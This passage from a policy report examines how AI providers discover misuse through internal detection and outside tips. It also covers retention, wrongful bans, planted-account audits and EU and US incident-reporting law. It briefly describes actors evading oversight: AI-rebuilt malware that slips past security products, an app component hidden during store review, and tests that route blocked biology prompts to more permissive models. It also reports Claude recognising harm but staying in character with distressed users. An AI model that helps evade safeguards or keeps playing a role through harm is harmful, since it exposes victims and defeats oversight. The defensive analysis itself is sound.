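More precise dates for the same cases would not help much, because there are so few cases. If discoveries occur independently, the uncertainty of an estimated rate depends mainly on how many discoveries the source has made. Anthropic attributes two of its nine discoveries of influence operations to tips. With two discoveries, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. To estimate a rate to within about 20%, a provider would need around 100 discoveries from that source, all of the same type of misuse and with usable dates. OpenAI had disrupted more than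 40 networks of all types in the 20 months to October 2025, so even a large provider might need years to collect that many, or would have to combine its records with those of other providers.

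## Dividing effort between sources and checking a provider's claims

A provider that wants to discover misuse sooner should spend its next hour of work where it will prevent the most harm, which may not be on the source that has produced the most cases so far. If analysts already check every tip on the day it arrives, another hour on tips won't uncover misuse any sooner, even if half of the provider's cases came from tips.

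Suppose a provider has time for one of three projects, each of which would take 100 hours.

| Project | Cases a year | Days saved per case | Total days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have someone read tips about intrusions at weekends | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Use a larger sample to find influence operations | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| Search for weapons projects every week | 2 | 40 | 80 |

The larger sample saves the most days but might prevent the least harm, because an influence operation can post for 25 days without reaching many people. By contrast, an intruder can copy a company's customer records in a day and a half, and a weapons group might finish its guidance software in 40 days. The provider has to estimate what would happen during the days it saves, and should give priority to preventing irreversible harm.

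### Which source is likely to see each harm first

In this table, "cases" means that a cell is based on at least one published case, and "reasoning" means that it is based only on what each source should be able to observe.

| Harm | Likely first source | Why | What the other source adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Internal detection (cases) | Operators plan and write before they post (cases) | Outsiders can name the people involved and trace where the content went (cases) |
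| Scams | Outside tips (one case) | Single exchanges look ordinary, but victims see the demand for money (reasoning) | The provider can connect different schemes run by the same group (cases) |
| Intrusions | Internal detection for large, fast campaigns and outside tips for small, slow ones (cases) | Heavy use sets off alarms that a patient attacker may avoid (reasoning) | Security firms can recover stolen data, and providers can see planned targets (cases) |
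| Weapons and biology | Internal detection (cases) | Design work leaves outsiders little to see until someone builds something (reasoning) | Governments may know who employs the user and whether any hardware exists (reasoning) |
| Threats of violence | Internal detection if the person confides in the model, otherwise friends, relatives or police (reasoning) | Some people describe a plan only to the model, others only to people they know (reasoning) | Each source may know about a weapon, a target or a date that the other does not (reasoning) |

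Early discovery matters much more for some influence operations than for others. Anthropic found that most of the content it examined drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media such as FM radio, satellite radio and global television. An hour spent investigating someone who writes for an established broadcaster will usually be more useful than an hour spent on a new network of fake accounts. Journalists and research groups are good at identifying who works for such broadcasters, so a provider should keep in touch with them even though its own systems find most operations first.

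To detect scams, the provider probably needs better contacts more than better classifiers. The Chinese studio that used Claude to play most of the singles on its dating apps also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Those suspicions would have been useful to the provider, but the users had no reason to report them to an AI company they might never have heard of. Apple and Google could examine the apps, but the studio had built a component that switched on only during app store review. Standing contacts at app stores, payment companies and messaging services could help the provider bring such suspicions together.

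The provider's own data also contained a weak signal. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A provider could easily record such passages and send them to reviewers.

Some intruders are making outside detection harder. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuild the malware until that product no longer detected it. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice. Victims and security firms may learn of such an operation late, while the rebuilding repeatedly passes through the provider's model. Providers therefore have good reason to spend more on detecting intrusions internally, although the Mexican thefts show that they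 can't rely on internal detection alone.

In weapons cases, governments can help most after the provider has found the account. Anthropic could not attribute the Chinese anti-torpedo project to a specific organisation, but an intelligence agency might be able to.

Threats of violence are not among the seven types of harm in Anthropic's September collection, so that row has the weakest support. An angry message, a crime novel and a real plan can look alike, and a provider may have only hours to respond. It should decide in advance what evidence justifies calling the police, and have someone on duty at night who can call them.

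### Retention and privacy

Longer retention gives a provider more to search when a tip arrives. In the two-rate model, tips begin in week 8, so a provider that deletes exchanges after 30 days would never have the full history of a tipped case. A provider that keeps them for 90 days would have the full history of about 77% of tipped cases, and one that keeps them for 180 days would have it for more than 99%. Keeping exchanges for years would add almost nothing in that model.

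Most stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. These conversations may contain medical worries, legal problems or political opinions. A hacker could steal them, an employee could read them out of curiosity, and a government could demand them. People who know that a company stores and scans their questions may also stop asking about sensitive subjects.

Monitoring can reach people who never chose to use the provider's service. Moonshot AI secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including those of an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The engineer's requests contained internal code and live credentials from several major companies, and the engineer believed that only Moonshot's model, Kimi, was processing them. Anthropic saw this confidential material while investigating Moonshot.

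Privacy advocates may also worry about what a provider does with such knowledge. Anthropic argues that AI companies will see threats that governments cannot, and that early insight into dual-use biology could support new policies and, in extreme cases, action by law enforcement. But its examples are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm, and it is reasonable to object to a private company gathering intelligence on such customers for these purposes.

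Supporters of monitoring can reply that misuse violates privacy too. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine for personal data and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers. Visitors to the resulting dark-web services could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Those people had no say in whether anyone monitored the hacktivist's conversations.

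Some customers also choose privacy protections to hide misuse, as the platform in the chikungunya case did with zero data retention. Anthropic argues that a provider must both verify users and keep some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely.

The objection applies most clearly to the ordinary conversations of people nobody suspects, while the reply applies most clearly to flagged exchanges and the most dangerous capabilities. A provider can therefore keep flagged exchanges for years and delete the rest after a few months. It can refuse to offer advanced biology capabilities with zero data retention unless it has verified the customer, and it can log every time an employee opens a conversation. Under these rules, the provider would still already have deleted the evidence if a tip exposed an old case that no system had flagged.

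### Wrongful bans, false tips and rivals

Lower thresholds send more conversations to reviewers, and even careful reviewers make mistakes. If they check 100 harmless conversations a day and misjudge 2% of them, the provider will ban two innocent customers a day, or about 730 a year.

Banning linked accounts also risks punishing someone whose own conversations were harmless, if the link is mistaken. Eight of the nine accounts in the Russian drone case showed only ordinary freelance work, and Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the actors in its weapons development cases. Such bans are sensible if the same people control all the accounts.

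Asking a user to prove their identity is a milder response than a ban. Anthropic's systems can require an identity check when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail it. But identity checks require people to hand over more personal data, and criminals can get around them. The group that attacked about 30 AI companies ran fake verification pages that relayed a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the group captured the verified session.

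An open tip channel attracts false reports. One operation aligned with the Chinese government planned to have many accounts report journalists from the Uyghur diaspora at the same time. Rewards for tips can also go to the people behind the misuse. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. A provider that pays for tips should therefore check how the informant learned of the misuse. A form that asks for account details, dates and original files would also help, because honest informants can often supply them and reviewers can check them quickly.

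Sharing information with rivals clearly helps, because a user blocked by one company can move to another. The chikungunya platform's developers wrote a software test that failed if a prohibited biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Zhipu, one of the Chinese labs that copied Claude, gave up on Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

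A company that warns a rival may reveal weaknesses in its own product, and its lawyers may worry about antitrust and privacy law. Errors can also spread, so that an innocent person banned by one provider loses access to several. To limit these risks, the sender can share identifiers and patterns of behaviour instead of whole conversations, and the recipient can choose to ban accounts only when its own data shows misuse.

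### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor can't judge a provider by the cases it chooses to publish. The auditor should ask for the following information about all of its confirmed cases, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary:

- The type of misuse, the source of the first signal, and the dates of onset, first signal, discovery, first ban and last known activity, with the evidence for each.
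- The reason the provider recorded for each ban on the day it made it.
- The number of tips it received from each kind of informant, how long each waited for a first reply, and how many led to a confirmed case.
- The share of tipped cases that internal systems had already flagged before the tip arrived.
- The number of bans it reversed on appeal.
- The results of tests with planted accounts, including tests that went badly.

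The recorded reason for a ban matters because a provider can ban an account without having discovered the misuse. Anthropic says most of the accounts behind the dating apps belonged to networks of Chinese proxies, and that its general enforcement against account abuse often catches such accounts. A provider could ban an account for using a proxy, learn of the fraud months later, and then count the earlier ban as a fast response to fraud.

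Statistics on reply times should account for tips that nobody answered. If a provider answers 30 of 50 tips within two days and ignores the rest, the average reply time for those 30 will look excellent.

Checking whether the provider had already flagged the cases exposed by tips helps show what it needs to fix. Suppose tips exposed 20 cases, and the provider's systems had already flagged nine of them. In those nine, the detectors worked but nobody acted on the flag in time, so the provider probably needs more reviewers or a better way to sort the queue. For the other 11, it needs better detection. The auditor should check the dates in the original logs, because a search made after the tip can create new flags on old exchanges.

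### A test with planted accounts

To measure recall directly, an auditor can plant accounts that imitate misuse and count how many the provider finds. Suppose the auditor plants 40 accounts and the provider finds 26 of them within 30 days:

recall at 30 days = 26 / 40 = 65%

If a provider's measured recall is 65% on 40 accounts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 78%. With 400 accounts and the same recall, it would run from about 60% to 70%. A provider that scores 65% one year and 70% the next, with 40 accounts each time, has not shown that it improved.

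The overall figure also depends on which kinds of misuse the auditor imitates. Suppose 20 of the accounts imitated scams and the provider found 17, while the other 20 imitated weapons work and it found nine. Recall is then 85% for scams and 45% for weapons work. If nine-tenths of the real misuse on the service were scams, overall recall would be about 81%. If nine-tenths were weapons work, it would be 49%. The auditor should therefore report each type separately, even though the intervals will be wider.

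The provider could find all 40 accounts by banning everyone who mentions a virus or a rocket. The auditor should therefore also plant harmless accounts that resemble the misuse, such as those of a vaccine researcher or a novelist writing about a bombing. If the provider bans six of 40 of these accounts, it has wrongly banned 15% of a group it should be able to recognise as harmless.

The provider's reviewers must not know which accounts are tests. Shared payment cards, similar email addresses or identical creation dates could reveal them. The auditor should count an account as found only if the provider's records show that someone recognised the imitated misuse, not if the account was banned for something else, such as using a proxy.

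Even a careful test doesn't show when the provider would have found the remaining 14 accounts. If the provider finds accounts at a constant rate, finding 65% within 30 days implies an average delay of about 29 days. But its systems may be unable to detect some of the 14, however long they run.

The auditor also has to invent the misuse, so the test can't measure recall for methods nobody has thought of. Safety and law restrict what the accounts may do, because an auditor shouldn't defraud real people or obtain working instructions for a weapon. The provider may find these accounts harder to detect than those of real abusers, or easier if the auditor's imitation is crude. The test also measures only internal detection, not outside tips.

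### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI models require reports of serious incidents, which include some misuse, but none appears to require providers to publish their recall or detection delays.

| Rules | Do they cover misuse by users? | Must a report state how the company found the case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the model's involvement led to serious harm | No |
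| California's SB 53 | Some, mainly when the harm is catastrophic | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Some, mainly when the risk is catastrophic | Probably not |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The European Commission (2025) mentions this duty in draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk systems.

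The code's section on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. Providers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cyberattacks count as breaches, so the code can cover a hacker who misuses a model. It probably doesn't cover an influence operation that the provider stops before anyone sees it.

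The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long the provider may take to discover the incident. If the Mexican thefts had happened in Europe, a provider could have heard about them from a security firm after two months and still met the deadline by reporting them within five days.

Reports under the code must include the start and end dates of the incident, the chain of events and, in the final version, an analysis of the root cause. They don't have to include the source of the first signal or the date the provider became aware of the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* says the official form of November 2025 follows the code's list. Adding those two fields would take providers very little effort, and the AI Office could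 then compare how long providers took to learn of incidents from each source.

The code encourages outside tips. Its examples of good monitoring include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and watching public forums for patterns of use. Signatories also agree to review police and media reports and to tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, which would help auditors who review an incident long after it happened.

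California's threshold is much higher. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes the law's catastrophic risks as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model committing crimes autonomously, or loss of control over a model. Using a model to help build a biological weapon could therefore cause a reportable incident, but the Cambodian scams and the Kenyan political posts would fall far below the threshold.

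California law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a State Assembly analysis. A report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Members of the public can also file reports, so California has an official channel for outside tips about the most serious cases.

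An outside auditor will learn little from individual incident reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents it hears about, according to CalMatters (2025).

New York and Illinois have similar laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the Illinois law largely follows the other two states' laws, including their rules on incident reports. All three therefore probably don't require a report to state how the incident was discovered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that all three exclude harm from information that was already public.

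According to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, companies in Illinois must report events including unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and any incident that signals a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last category could cover serious misuse before anyone is hurt. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says companies must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that detects misuse late can therefore still report it on time, as in Europe.

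Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary.

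These audits test compliance with the law, so a developer could pass without measuring its recall. But from January 2028, the law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering topics including incident response. If a developer promised in its framework to answer tips within two days or to test its detectors with planted accounts, an auditor would have a specific claim to check.
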